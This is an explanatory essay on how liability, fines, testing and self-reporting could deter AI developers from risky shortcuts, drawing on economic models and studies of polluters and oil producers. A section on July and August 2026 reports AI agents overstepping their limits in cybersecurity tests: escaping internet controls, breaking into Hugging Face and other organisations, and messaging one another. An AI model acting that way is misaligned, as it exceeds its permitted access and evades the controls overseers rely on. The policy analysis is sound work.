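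If developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would make the right choices without further regulation. But Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a developer never has to pay more than its revenue. Suppose an algorithm would earn its developer $10 billion, which is also its full value to users, and has a 10% chance of doing $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 billion, so nobody should release it untested. But the developer has a 90% chance of keeping $10 billion and a 10% chance of ending up with nothing, so it goes ahead.

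A compulsory trial changes this by showing whether the algorithm is harmful before the developer releases it. The developer would have to hand over all its revenue from a harmful algorithm, so it has nothing to gain by releasing one. Even limited liability is then enough to make the developer release the algorithm if it is harmless and withhold it otherwise. The main drawback is the delay, which matters little if the trial is short compared with the product's useful life.

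Guerreiro and colleagues find that requiring official approval without liability works less well. The regulator would block the most harmful algorithms, but because other people would still bear the harm from those it approved, the developer would choose a more dangerous design than it should. The case for combining testing with liability depends heavily on the trial revealing the true harm, so the combination would not help with a system that behaved well in trials and caused harm later.

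In the 2026 version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles reach a different conclusion. They assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and that the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. Making developers pay for actual harm then fails even if they can afford it, because they underestimate how much they will have to pay. The regulator could adjust a tax on expected harm for each developer's optimism, but developers would pretend to be more pessimistic to reduce the tax. The best policy, which does not involve liability, is for the regulator to decide whether an algorithm needs a trial and then use the results to approve or withdraw it.

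The two versions are less contradictory than they look. In the main model of the 2026 version, the developer has already designed its algorithm, so approval cannot encourage it to choose a riskier design. If developers are too optimistic and can also choose how much risk to take, there are reasons for both approval and liability.

Other recent models lead to different conclusions. In a model by Gans (2025), taxes imposed before any harm can produce the best outcome. Guerreiro and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result to their assumption that developers have private beliefs about the risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) study a regulator that does not know how firms learn about their products, and favour limiting the number of users and adjusting that limit as evidence arrives. Chen and Hua (2026) examine how to design liability for catastrophic risks.

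### How large a role for tort law

Most participants in the AI policy debate accept some mixture of liability and regulation, but disagree about which to rely on more. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that tort law should mainly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. They doubted that tort law could deal with very large harms or adapt quickly enough, and worried that strict liability would hinder innovation. They also saw the law governing the nuclear industry as a possible model.

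In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability addresses the basic problem that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. For climate change, he prefers a tax, because governments can measure emissions but cannot trace a flood to one power station. He thinks AI is the reverse, since it is hard to say how much each of a developer's decisions adds to the danger but often possible to trace an accident to a particular system. Regulators also have to estimate the danger, and must do so before they have seen anything go wrong.

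Weil also argues that regulation can enforce established precautions but is poor at making companies look for new ones. This matters because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. For the same reason, he rejects the nuclear model's cap on liability. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can limit its owner's liability, but in AI he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, also favour liability as the main method. They criticised as unrealistic a draft European rule that training data should be complete and free of errors.

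Weil answers the objection that courts move slowly by arguing that legislatures could set the liability rules in advance. He answers the objection that reckless developers would ignore the threat of liability by pointing to his proposal for compulsory insurance. Developers could release a system only if they persuaded an insurer to cover them or raised enough money to cover themselves. He admits that this is partly regulation, since it resembles a licence, with an insurer instead of an official judging whether the system is safe enough.

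Weil's least convincing claim is that companies facing liability would probably adopt any precaution that was clearly worth requiring. The developer in the example would not, because liability alone gives it too little reason to take its safety step. His argument therefore depends on large awards after near misses or on insurance that covers far more than the company owns. If courts cannot make those awards and insurers will not sell that cover, a rule requiring the step is still needed.

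Weil himself accepts some direct regulation. He would consider security rules combined with government help, for instance, because companies may be unable to protect their models from foreign governments' hackers. He also thinks tort law is poorly suited to dealing with election interference.

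## Whether the state can judge the risk and observe the act

To penalise dangerous acts, the state has to judge how dangerous they are and find out who committed them. How much it should rely on such penalties depends partly on how often it would get these things wrong and how serious its mistakes would be.

### What a wrong estimate does

If an authority overestimates the probability of harm by a factor of *k*, it will charge a strict fine of *kqh* instead of *qh*. The fine deters everyone who gains less than *kqh* from the act, including people who gain more than *qh* and ought to go ahead.

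The substandard chemical tank has a 10% chance of causing $10 million of harm. If the authority thinks the chance is 50%, *k* is 5, and the authority charges $5 million for a tank whose expected harm is $1 million. An owner who would gain $3 million from the tank gives it up, and society is $2 million worse off.

Underestimates do damage too, but often less. Suppose 500 firms could use such a tank, with gains spread evenly from zero to $5 million. The $5 million fine makes 400 firms give up tanks they should keep, at an average cost to society of $2 million each, or $800 million in total. If the authority instead puts the chance of a rupture at 2%, it charges only $200,000. Then 80 firms keep tanks they should give up, at an average cost of $400,000 each, or $32 million. The cost to society per act from an underestimate can never exceed the act's expected harm, while the cost from an overestimate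 can be several times that harm.

This comparison depends on some firms gaining a lot. Without the 350 firms with gains above $1.5 million, the overestimate would cost $12.5 million and the underestimate would still cost $32 million. If most AI safety steps cost much less than the harm they prevent, setting fines too low is the greater danger.

A fine can also be wrong when the authority's estimate is right, because politicians have to win elections. Langlais and Obidzinski model a vote between two candidates who each propose a type of sanction and a fine. Voters who would commit the act want a low fine. The rest share in the revenue and lose nothing when others give up the act, so they want a fine above their own estimate of the expected harm.

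Suppose an act has a 15% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and voters' gains from it range evenly up to $2 million. If detection is certain, the best fine is $1.5 million. If voters put the chance of harm at 8%, most of them favour committing the act, and the fine that wins the vote is $400,000. If they put it at 12%, most favour refraining, and the winning fine rises to $1.6 million. Hardly any voters develop AI, so the model suggests they would favour high fines for developers, although it leaves out lobbying by AI companies.

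### Judging fault without an exact fine

A fault-based fine does not correct a mistake about *q*. An authority that thought the tank had a 50% chance of rupturing would also find the owner with the $3 million gain at fault. The advantage of a fault-based rule is that the authority only has to know whether the expected harm exceeds the gain, not by how much.

The example developer saves $300 million by skipping its safety step. With $1 trillion at stake, skipping it is unreasonable if doing so adds more than a 1-in-3,333 chance of a catastrophe. Suppose the authority's experts estimate the added chance at between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 50. A strict fine could then range from $500 million to $20 billion. But every estimate is above 1 in 3,333, so the experts all agree that the developer should take the step, and the authority can find it at fault for skipping it.

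Fault-based rules also protect against mistakes about the probability of detection. Suppose the authority believes it catches one violation in ten when it catches half. For an expected harm of $1 billion, it would set a fine of $10 billion, and a developer would expect to pay $5 billion. Under a strict rule, the developer would spend $2 billion on a step that prevented only $1 billion of expected harm, whereas under a fault-based rule it could skip that step without paying a fine.

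The protection disappears if the authority often misjudges fault. Shavell gives the example of a lost hiker who does not break into an empty cabin to phone for help because he fears punishment. If the authority wrongly condemned half of the reasonable decisions it examined, the developer in the last example would expect to pay $2.5 billion for skipping the $2 billion step, so it would take the step. A $1 billion fine would avoid this, because the developer would expect to pay only $250 million for skipping it. That fine would still deter the $300 million shortcut, which would cost an average of $500 million in fines. When judgements of fault are unreliable, a fine moderately above what the shortcut saves is safer than a very large one.

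### Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe

Insurers estimate the risk of car crashes by counting them, but the state can't do this for a catastrophe that has never happened. Ruling out a 1-in-1,000 risk per release with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe, and ruling out a 1-in-200 risk would take about 600. The systems would also have to be similar, but developers keep releasing more capable ones.

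An authority could instead estimate the chance of each step that leads to a catastrophe. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of acting against its instructions, the safeguards have a 10% chance of failing to stop it, and the damage then has a 10% chance of spreading out of control. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. But if each figure could be three times too high or too low, the true probability could be between about 1 in 27,000 and 1 in 37. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the right strict fine would be between about $37 million and $27 billion.

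Developers know more about their own models than an authority does, but the authority could not simply base fines on their estimates. The developer in the example would save $900 million in fines by reporting a risk of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the state's position as an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. The report favours letting companies design their own methods of managing risk and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies verify their claims. Checking whether a company's evidence supports its claims is easier than estimating *q* independently, though it still requires people who understand the models.

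### The incidents of July and August 2026

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a government institute disclosed that AI agents had targeted real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. The incidents did little harm compared with what people fear from advanced AI, but they are some evidence about the risk.

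In July, agents in OpenAI's internal tests escaped controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot".

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's data.

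The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, according to a technical paper from the institute that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog (Willison (2026)). The institute knew of no real-world harm, but Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that it treated the matter as a serious security incident. Although the institute specialises in testing advanced models, the agents' behaviour was more severe than it had anticipated, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

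The institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8%. Anthropic found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The institute's rate is almost 2,000 times Anthropic's, partly because the institute counted failed attempts while Anthropic counted successful break-ins. The test conditions also differed, since the institute's researchers had deliberately given the models internet access (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

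Neither rate shows how often agents would do this in ordinary use. OpenAI told Axios that the institute's tests used reduced safeguards and did not reflect ordinary conditions. Anthropic judged that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked what its models did. A tester could probably also raise or lower the rate of such behaviour by changing the share of impossible tasks. OpenAI's agents left messages for one another during their tests, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

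The runs were not independent either. OpenAI's agents shared what they had discovered, so one agent's success made others more likely to succeed. Four of Anthropic's six runs reached the same organisation. Even an exact rate of such intrusions would not measure how often they would lead to a catastrophe.

The incidents should still change an authority's estimate of the risk. Suppose it had thought that *q* was equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 500, an average of about 1 in 950, and that a near miss like these was ten times as likely under the higher figure. After one near miss, it should put a 91% probability on the higher figure, and its average estimate should rise to about 1 in 550. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm would rise from $1.05 billion to $1.83 billion. If a near miss were only twice as likely under the higher figure, the expected harm would rise to $1.37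 billion. The authority would have to guess how much more likely a near miss was under the higher figure.

It is easier to judge whether the organisations took reasonable precautions. Anthropic listed several measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely, such as checking for internet access before the tests and monitoring the logs as the tests ran. A check that costs $1 million is worth making even if it reduces the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by only one in a million. An authority would not need a good estimate of *q* to fine a developer for skipping a check like this.

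### Penalising what the state can observe

An authority that cannot estimate the risk can still penalise conduct it can observe. It can fine a developer that fails to run a required test, fails to report an incident or breaks its own published safety plan. Officials check this conduct as a *proxy* for safety because they cannot measure safety directly. But developers may respond by doing more of what officials check and less other safety work.

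Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers and cannot quickly hire more. Some run standard tests, which a regulator can count, and the others look for unexpected failures, which it cannot. In each kind of work, the first 50 researchers reduce the expected harm by $400 million and the next 50 by only $100 million. The developer puts 50 on each, for a total reduction of $800 million.

If the regulator then requires enough tests to occupy all 100 researchers, the reduction in expected harm falls to $500 million. The developer complies fully, but the public is $300 million worse off. For a careless developer whose 100 researchers had done no safety work, the same rule would reduce expected harm by $500 million. Requiring only as many tests as 50 researchers could run would achieve $400 million of that reduction without disrupting the careful developer.

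Another weakness of fines for breaking a published plan is that they reward vague plans. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to run 20 named tests. A regulator could require more detail, but it would then have to decide which details mattered for safety.

The incidents of 2026 all happened during safety tests, which a regulator that simply counted tests would have treated as good conduct. Anthropic concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in. A rule that requires dangerous tests therefore also has to cover how developers contain and monitor those tests.

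### Hiding the act

A penalty for an act gives people a reason to hide it. Suppose the example developer faces a $2 billion fine and a 50% chance of detection. Skipping the safety step would cost it $1 billion on average, so it takes the step. But if spending $100 million on concealment would cut the chance of detection to 5%, skipping the step would cost an average of only $200 million, including the concealment, and the developer would skip it to gain $300 million.

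The authority could raise the fine, but this would make concealment more valuable. Each percentage point the developer takes off the chance of detection saves it $20 million in expected fines if the fine is $2 billion, and $100 million if the fine is $10 billion. A developer that conceals risky decisions by not keeping records of them will also find it harder to work out what went wrong after an accident.

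A reckless decision is also easier to hide than a large accident, because if it harms nobody, only people inside the company may know about it.

### Paying less for a confession

The state can make concealment less attractive by charging less to parties that report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, add this option to Becker's model. The authority examines each party with probability *p* and charges a fine *f* if it finds a violation. A party that reports its own violation pays a smaller amount, *r*, and avoids the examination. It will report if

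*r* ≤ *pf*,

because *pf* is what it would expect to pay if it kept quiet. In an example from Shavell, a violator facing a 50% chance of a $100 fine will confess if doing so costs $49.99.

If the authority sets *r* equal to *pf*, everyone who commits the violation reports it. The violation costs them as much as before, so the same people commit it. The authority saves money because it no longer has to examine those who confess.

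Suppose 1,000 firms could use the substandard tank and 600 of them gain enough to use it despite the expected fine. The authority inspects one firm in four, at $20,000 per inspection, and fines violators $4 million. If it allows self-reporting, it charges firms that confess $1 million and inspects one in four of the rest.

| | Without self-reporting | With self-reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use the tank | 600 | 600 |
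| Inspections | 250 | 100 |
| Cost of inspections | $5 million | $2 million |
| Firms that pay a fine | 150 pay $4 million each | 600 pay $1 million each |
| Total fines | $600 million | $600 million |

The owners also face less risk, since each pays $1 million for sure instead of having a one-in-four chance of losing $4 million. If they report early, the authority may be able to limit the harm. The authority still has to inspect the firms that report nothing, or nobody would have a reason to confess. If inspectors sometimes make mistakes, every firm they penalise is innocent, because all the guilty ones have already confessed.

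Self-reporting costs more than it saves if payments are expensive to process. In the example, the authority handles 450 more payments under self-reporting. If each costs $10,000 to process, the extra $4.5 million exceeds the $3 million saved on inspections. Kaplow and Shavell think this is one reason the police do not ask drivers to report their own bad turns.

A party might also confess to something minor to hide something worse. Suppose a firm that admits to poor record-keeping pays $200,000, while one that admits to using the tank pays $1 million. If admitting to poor records exempted a firm from inspection, firms using the tank would admit only to poor records. Under Kaplow and Shavell's solution, the authority would still inspect about 21% of the firms that admitted to poor records, compared with 25% of those that admitted to nothing. An AI regulator would similarly have to keep inspecting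 developers that reported only small incidents.

### When reporting fails

Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why parties may not report themselves. The discount may be too small, which they thought was often true in practice. Parties may underestimate the chance or size of the fine, or may not realise they have committed a violation. Some may also know the authority is unlikely to catch them. A tank owner that puts its chance of detection at 5% expects to pay only $200,000 if it keeps quiet, so it will not pay $1 million to confess.

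The last reason is a serious problem when regulating AI developers, because the only evidence of a near miss may be in their own logs. If the authority has a 1% chance of discovering a violation that carries a $2 billion fine, the fine for a developer that confesses can be no more than $20 million, which is the expected fine for staying silent. That is far too little to deter a shortcut that saves $300 million. Self-reporting reduces what the authority must spend to achieve a given level of deterrence, but it cannot make up for weak detection.

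Bad publicity makes confession even less attractive. Suppose the example developer would lose $300 million in business if the public learned of a violation. With a $2 billion fine and a 10% chance of detection, keeping quiet would cost it $230 million on average. Confessing would cost it $300 million even if the fine were zero, so the state would have to pay the developer to come forward.

A developer can also avoid finding out what its models have done. Suppose the law imposed a $50 million fine for every incident like those Anthropic found, and outsiders were unlikely to notice such incidents. A developer that reviewed its old test records, found three incidents and reported them would owe $150 million. To encourage such reviews, the authority could impose only a very small fine for incidents that a developer finds and reports itself, or penalise developers for failing to look.

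### Who discovered the incidents

Different people discovered the 2026 incidents, and some went unnoticed for months.

| Incident | Who discovered it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and an OpenAI alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its agents' role | 16 July (Hugging Face) and 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic's models access three organisations, the earliest in April | Anthropic, in a review on 23 and 24 July | 30 July |
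| Agents act without permission in the AI Security Institute's tests, 25 to 28 July | The institute, on 28 July | By 4 August |

The institute acted fastest. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, it noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

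Anthropic reached two of the three organisations whose systems its models had entered, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A harm-based sanction would probably have missed these cases too, because nobody would have complained. Anthropic began its review only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident two days earlier. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a confession reveals only the confessing party's act. If one company's report prompts others to search their records, that is a reason to set the reporting company's sanction even lower than the model does.

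Self-reporting would have helped little before July, because OpenAI had not recognised the danger. In late May, about eight weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, one of its teams noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that finding was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. An inspector with access to the company's records might have recognised the danger.

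Outside investigators can find only what they have permission to examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to analyse the incident, but limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warning signs in May. A regulator with the power to inspect could choose which dates to examine.

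## Whether firms respond as the theory predicts

If the theory is right, a company that can avoid paying for harm will take less care, and one facing a larger expected fine will break fewer rules. Economists have tested these predictions on polluters, oil producers, employers and drivers. Many of their studies use a change in the law, a cut-off or random selection, because careful and careless firms differ in too many ways for a simple comparison to be useful.

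### Putting dangerous work in small firms

A company can shield its money from large claims by moving its dangerous work into a separate small firm. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs of this in the entry of small firms into American industries between 1967 and 1980. They focused on diseases that appear long after workers are exposed to a hazard, because the delay gives a company years to put its assets beyond the reach of claimants.

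Ringleb and Wiggins link changes in American liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky industries. They conclude that companies may be spinning off hazardous work on a significant scale. But entry rates do not show why people founded these firms. The federal government also began regulating workplace safety in the early 1970s, and founders may have hoped that a small firm would face fewer inspections as well as smaller claims.

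Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, tested the idea on spills and other unintended releases of pollution. They compared American states with and without strict liability for polluters, which states had introduced at different times. They found that strict liability made releases rarer and less severe, but only after allowing for the possibility that pollution problems had influenced which states adopted it. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, since liability threatens them less, but their number had not necessarily grown. These findings support the theory's claim about care more than they support Ringleb and Wiggins's claim about the founding of new firms.

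### Parent companies that no longer had to pay

A Supreme Court ruling gave economists a clearer test. The Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up, even after the sites have closed. The average cleanup on the government's priority list costs $43 million, which can bankrupt a subsidiary and raise the question of whether its parent company has to pay the rest.

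Before 1998, American appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company was liable for its subsidiary's pollution. In seven of the eleven regions, a parent could be liable because it controlled its subsidiary or had the power to. In the other four, it was usually not liable unless it had abused the corporate form, for instance through fraud. In United States v. Bestfoods, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself. The ruling changed little in the four regions and gave parents in the other seven much better protection.

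Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared how pollution changed in the two groups of regions, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Plants in the seven regions increased their toxic ground pollution by 5% to 9% relative to plants in the other regions. The sample in the paper's 2020 version covers 1994 to 2003 and includes 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each. The main estimates compare plants with the same parent company, so a company-wide change in attitude to pollution would not explain the result.

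Several further findings fit the theory:

- Plants that had no parent company did not pollute more after the ruling.
- The increase was larger at less solvent subsidiaries, whose parents were the most likely to have faced a bill.
- Production and employment did not change measurably, but plants made 15% to 17% fewer of the changes to equipment and processes that reduce pollution.
- The share of subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%.

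The last finding suggests that the ruling affected finances as well as care. Parents may have left less money in their subsidiaries once a subsidiary's bankruptcy cost them less. Substances known to harm people increased about as much as the others.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Plants report their own emissions, and nearly 85% of the observations show no ground pollution at all, so the estimated percentage change is sensitive to how one handles the zeros. Akey and Appel obtained similar results with a different adjustment and among plants that were already polluting the ground. They measured pollution in pounds, though, and could not determine how much harm it did.

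Investors seem to have understood that the case mattered to parent companies. When the Supreme Court heard arguments, shares in parent companies with many plants in the affected regions rose by roughly 1% relative to those of other parent companies. They did not move when the Court announced its decision almost eleven weeks later, perhaps because investors already expected it.

### Making oil producers post a bond

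Texas did the opposite of the Supreme Court and made it harder to escape liability. An oil or gas well that has stopped producing needs plugging, or it may leak methane and contaminate groundwater. Small producers could take a well's last profits and go bankrupt before paying to plug it. In 2001 the state passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond, a guarantee that the state can claim if the producer abandons its wells.

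Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that the bond requirement substantially improved small firms' environmental record and reduced their output. Producers had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, from March 2002 to February 2003. Because the regulator had assigned the renewal months, firms could not choose when to comply, and Boomhower could compare firms that already had a bond with similar firms that did not.

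The smallest producers were the most likely to leave. The *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow”* gives the share of firms in each size group that left the industry in the year before the rule took effect and in the year it did:

| Size of producer | Year before | Year of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
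| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

These were very small businesses. Three fifths of Texas producers had yearly revenue below about $250,000, and plugging one well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000.

After the rule took effect, the number of wells that departing firms abandoned without plugging fell from about 16 a month to about three. The rate at which producers broke water-protection rules fell by almost a quarter, and the rate of blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrollably, fell by 69%. The blowout figure is the weakest of these, because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms and had to use statewide totals. When he compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, which had not changed its rule, he estimated that blowouts fell by 51%.

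Some of the improvement came from firms closing. Insurers set the price of a bond according to a producer's finances and safety record, and *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that the producers with the worst environmental records closed. Larger firms with better records took over most of their production. Violations by large producers hardly changed, as one would expect if they had already been paying for the harm they did.

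Boomhower's evidence suggests that the rule did not chill worthwhile production, because the output that Texas lost came from expensive wells whose cost to society may have exceeded their benefit. The rule may still have closed some wells worth operating.

The bonds did not solve the problem permanently. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise*, reports that the state's bill for plugging and cleaning up abandoned wells has reached a record $202 million. In 2025 the legislature addressed the problem more directly by requiring producers to plug wells that have been inactive for at least 15 years, a rule the state must start enforcing in September 2027 (The Texas Tribune, 2025). The state will then be able to penalise a producer for failing to plug a well, without waiting for a leak or a bankruptcy.

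### Selling the liability

A large company can also avoid the cost of plugging an old well by selling it to a financially weaker firm. Suppose plugging the well will cost $100,000 and the buyer has a 40% chance of going bankrupt before doing so. The buyer expects to pay $60,000, so the sale leaves the two firms $40,000 better off on average, at the public's expense, even if the buyer runs the well no better than the seller did.

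Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, studied sales of oil and gas wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas between 1992 and 2023. About 8% of wells changed hands in a typical year, and low-earning wells were especially likely to go to low-earning firms. Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar unsold wells. NBER's summary of the research, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that the gap is widest for wells that small firms bought.

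Some of these sales have an innocent explanation. A small firm may have lower costs and so be able to keep an old well running at a profit, and wells sold to small firms were more likely to stay in production. But total output after a sale was about the same as for unsold wells, so the sales increased the environmental risk without producing noticeably more oil and gas. Because firms choose which wells to sell, the 5 points may partly reflect differences between the wells.

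### Inspections and fines for breaking safety rules

The studies of limited assets concern who pays for harm. With act-based sanctions, another question is whether firms that can afford a fine change their behaviour when an authority looks for violations.

The best evidence comes from California, where the state's safety agency randomly chose some companies in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not selected. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The inspected companies had no measurable loss of sales or jobs, so there was no sign that inspections had discouraged useful activity.

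Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found a similar effect in a federal programme that also chose some workplaces at random. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, they estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of about 9%. The agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing workplaces where inspections would prevent the most.

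Neither study isolates the effect of the threat of a fine. An inspector also points out hazards that the employer may not have noticed, and a company that wants to avoid injuries will fix them whatever the penalty. The comparison also misses any extra care that companies took because they knew an inspector might come, since both groups faced that possibility.

Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*. They found that an additional fine reduced the rate of violations across the state by about two thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

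Suppose a state has ten mills that each commit three violations a year. If fining one mill cuts violations at all ten by two thirds, it prevents 20 of the 30. A study of only the fined mill would capture two of those 20, making the fine seem to have little effect. In the theory, the other mills raise their estimates of *p* when they see the regulator fine one of them. However, regulators choose when to fine and may do so when they are becoming stricter in other ways, which would make the fine look more effective than it is.

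Publicity can also improve compliance. From 2009, the federal workplace safety agency issued press releases about companies whose penalties exceeded a cut-off. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared companies just above and just below the cut-off. The press releases improved compliance at other workplaces, and one release had as much effect as 210 inspections. The evidence suggests that employers were mainly worried about how their own workers would respond.

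### The Harrington paradox

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, American regulators seldom checked factories for pollution and rarely punished the violators they found. The expected fine was small compared with the cost of complying, yet most firms seemed to comply most of the time. Economists call this the *Harrington paradox*, after Winston Harrington, who described it in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988).

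Harrington's own explanation was that regulators watch past violators more closely, so a firm that breaks the rules risks extra scrutiny as well as a fine.

Suppose complying with a rule costs a factory $100,000 a year and the maximum fine is $150,000. If inspectors visited one factory in six at random, breaking the rule would cost $25,000 on average, so no factory would comply. The regulator could instead divide the factories into a lenient group and a strict group, and inspect 10% of the lenient group and 50% of the strict group each year. A factory caught breaking the rule in the lenient group moves to the strict group, and can return only when an inspector finds it complying.

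A factory that never complies ends up permanently in the strict group and pays an average of $75,000 a year in fines. A factory that complies only when it is in the strict group spends one year in six there, and its average cost, including fines, is about $29,000 a year. It therefore complies in the strict group even though the expected fine of $75,000 is less than the $100,000 cost of complying. The regulator still inspects only about one factory in six each year.

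This shows how a small fine can have more influence than its size suggests. But the factories in the example comply only one year in six, so the mechanism alone does not explain why most firms would comply most of the time.

Other economists have proposed additional reasons. Regulators may go easier on firms that report their own violations. In *Regulatory Dealing*, Heyes and Rickman (1999) suggest that a regulator may overlook a violation at one of a company's sites in return for compliance at another. Some managers may also care about the environment or their self-image.

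In *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, Nyborg and Telle (2006) question whether there is a paradox at all. Inspections in Norway were infrequent, and penalties for small violations were light. Inspectors found minor violations at about 80% of firms but no serious violations, which carried severe penalties. Firms therefore broke the rules when penalties were light and obeyed them when penalties were severe, as Becker's model predicts. A regulator that counted only serious violations would have reported almost perfect compliance.

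Harrington's mechanism still seems to matter in practice. The US Environmental Protection Agency fines repeat violators of air-pollution rules much more heavily. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates that treating all violators alike would raise the damage from pollution by 164% if total fines stayed the same. That estimate comes from a model of how plants decide to invest in cleaner equipment, so it depends on the model being roughly right.

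### Certainty and severity

Becker's argument for rare, heavy fines assumes that people respond only to the average penalty. Most studies vary either the chance of detection or the size of the penalty, but not both.

Drink-driving penalties provide good evidence on whether severity deters. In Washington State, a driver whose blood alcohol reaches 0.08% faces a conviction for drink-driving, and one who reaches 0.15% faces a larger fine, a longer minimum jail term and a longer loss of licence. A driver who measures 0.079% is much like one who measures 0.081%, so any sudden difference in their later behaviour is probably due to the penalty. Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, found that drivers just over the lower threshold were about 2 percentage points less likely to reoffend, a fall of 17%. Crossing the higher threshold reduced reoffending by a further percentage point, a fall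 of 9%.

Severity therefore matters, at least for people the police have already caught. These drivers had experienced the penalty, but Becker's argument relies on penalties deterring people who have probably never faced one. Some may also have reoffended less because they could not legally drive, although Hansen concludes that deterrence explains most of the effect.

The evidence that certain punishment deters is broader. *Deterrence: A Review of the Evidence by a Criminologist for Economists* (Nagin, 2013) reviewed research on crime and found much more consistent support for the deterrent effect of certain punishment than for that of severe punishment. The likelihood of being caught by the police deters people most, which agrees with what judges told Becker.

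More frequent inspections may do little to raise compliance if they miss the worst offenders. In an experiment with an environmental regulator in India, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) doubled the inspection rate for a random group of factories. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* reports that compliance rose only slightly. The extra inspections were assigned at random and found fewer of the worst polluters than those the regulator targeted itself. The authors estimate that a targeted inspection reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

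The evidence counts against relying on a tiny chance of an enormous fine, but it does not show that small fines are enough. The mills responded to fines but ignored warnings, and Norwegian firms complied where the penalty for a serious violation was severe. A regulator probably does best by catching violators often enough that firms notice, and fining them more than the violation saved them.

### Comparing the two kinds of sanction directly

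An ideal test would assign some firms an act-based sanction and others a harm-based one with the same expected penalty. No government has an obvious reason to do this, and existing records are a poor substitute.

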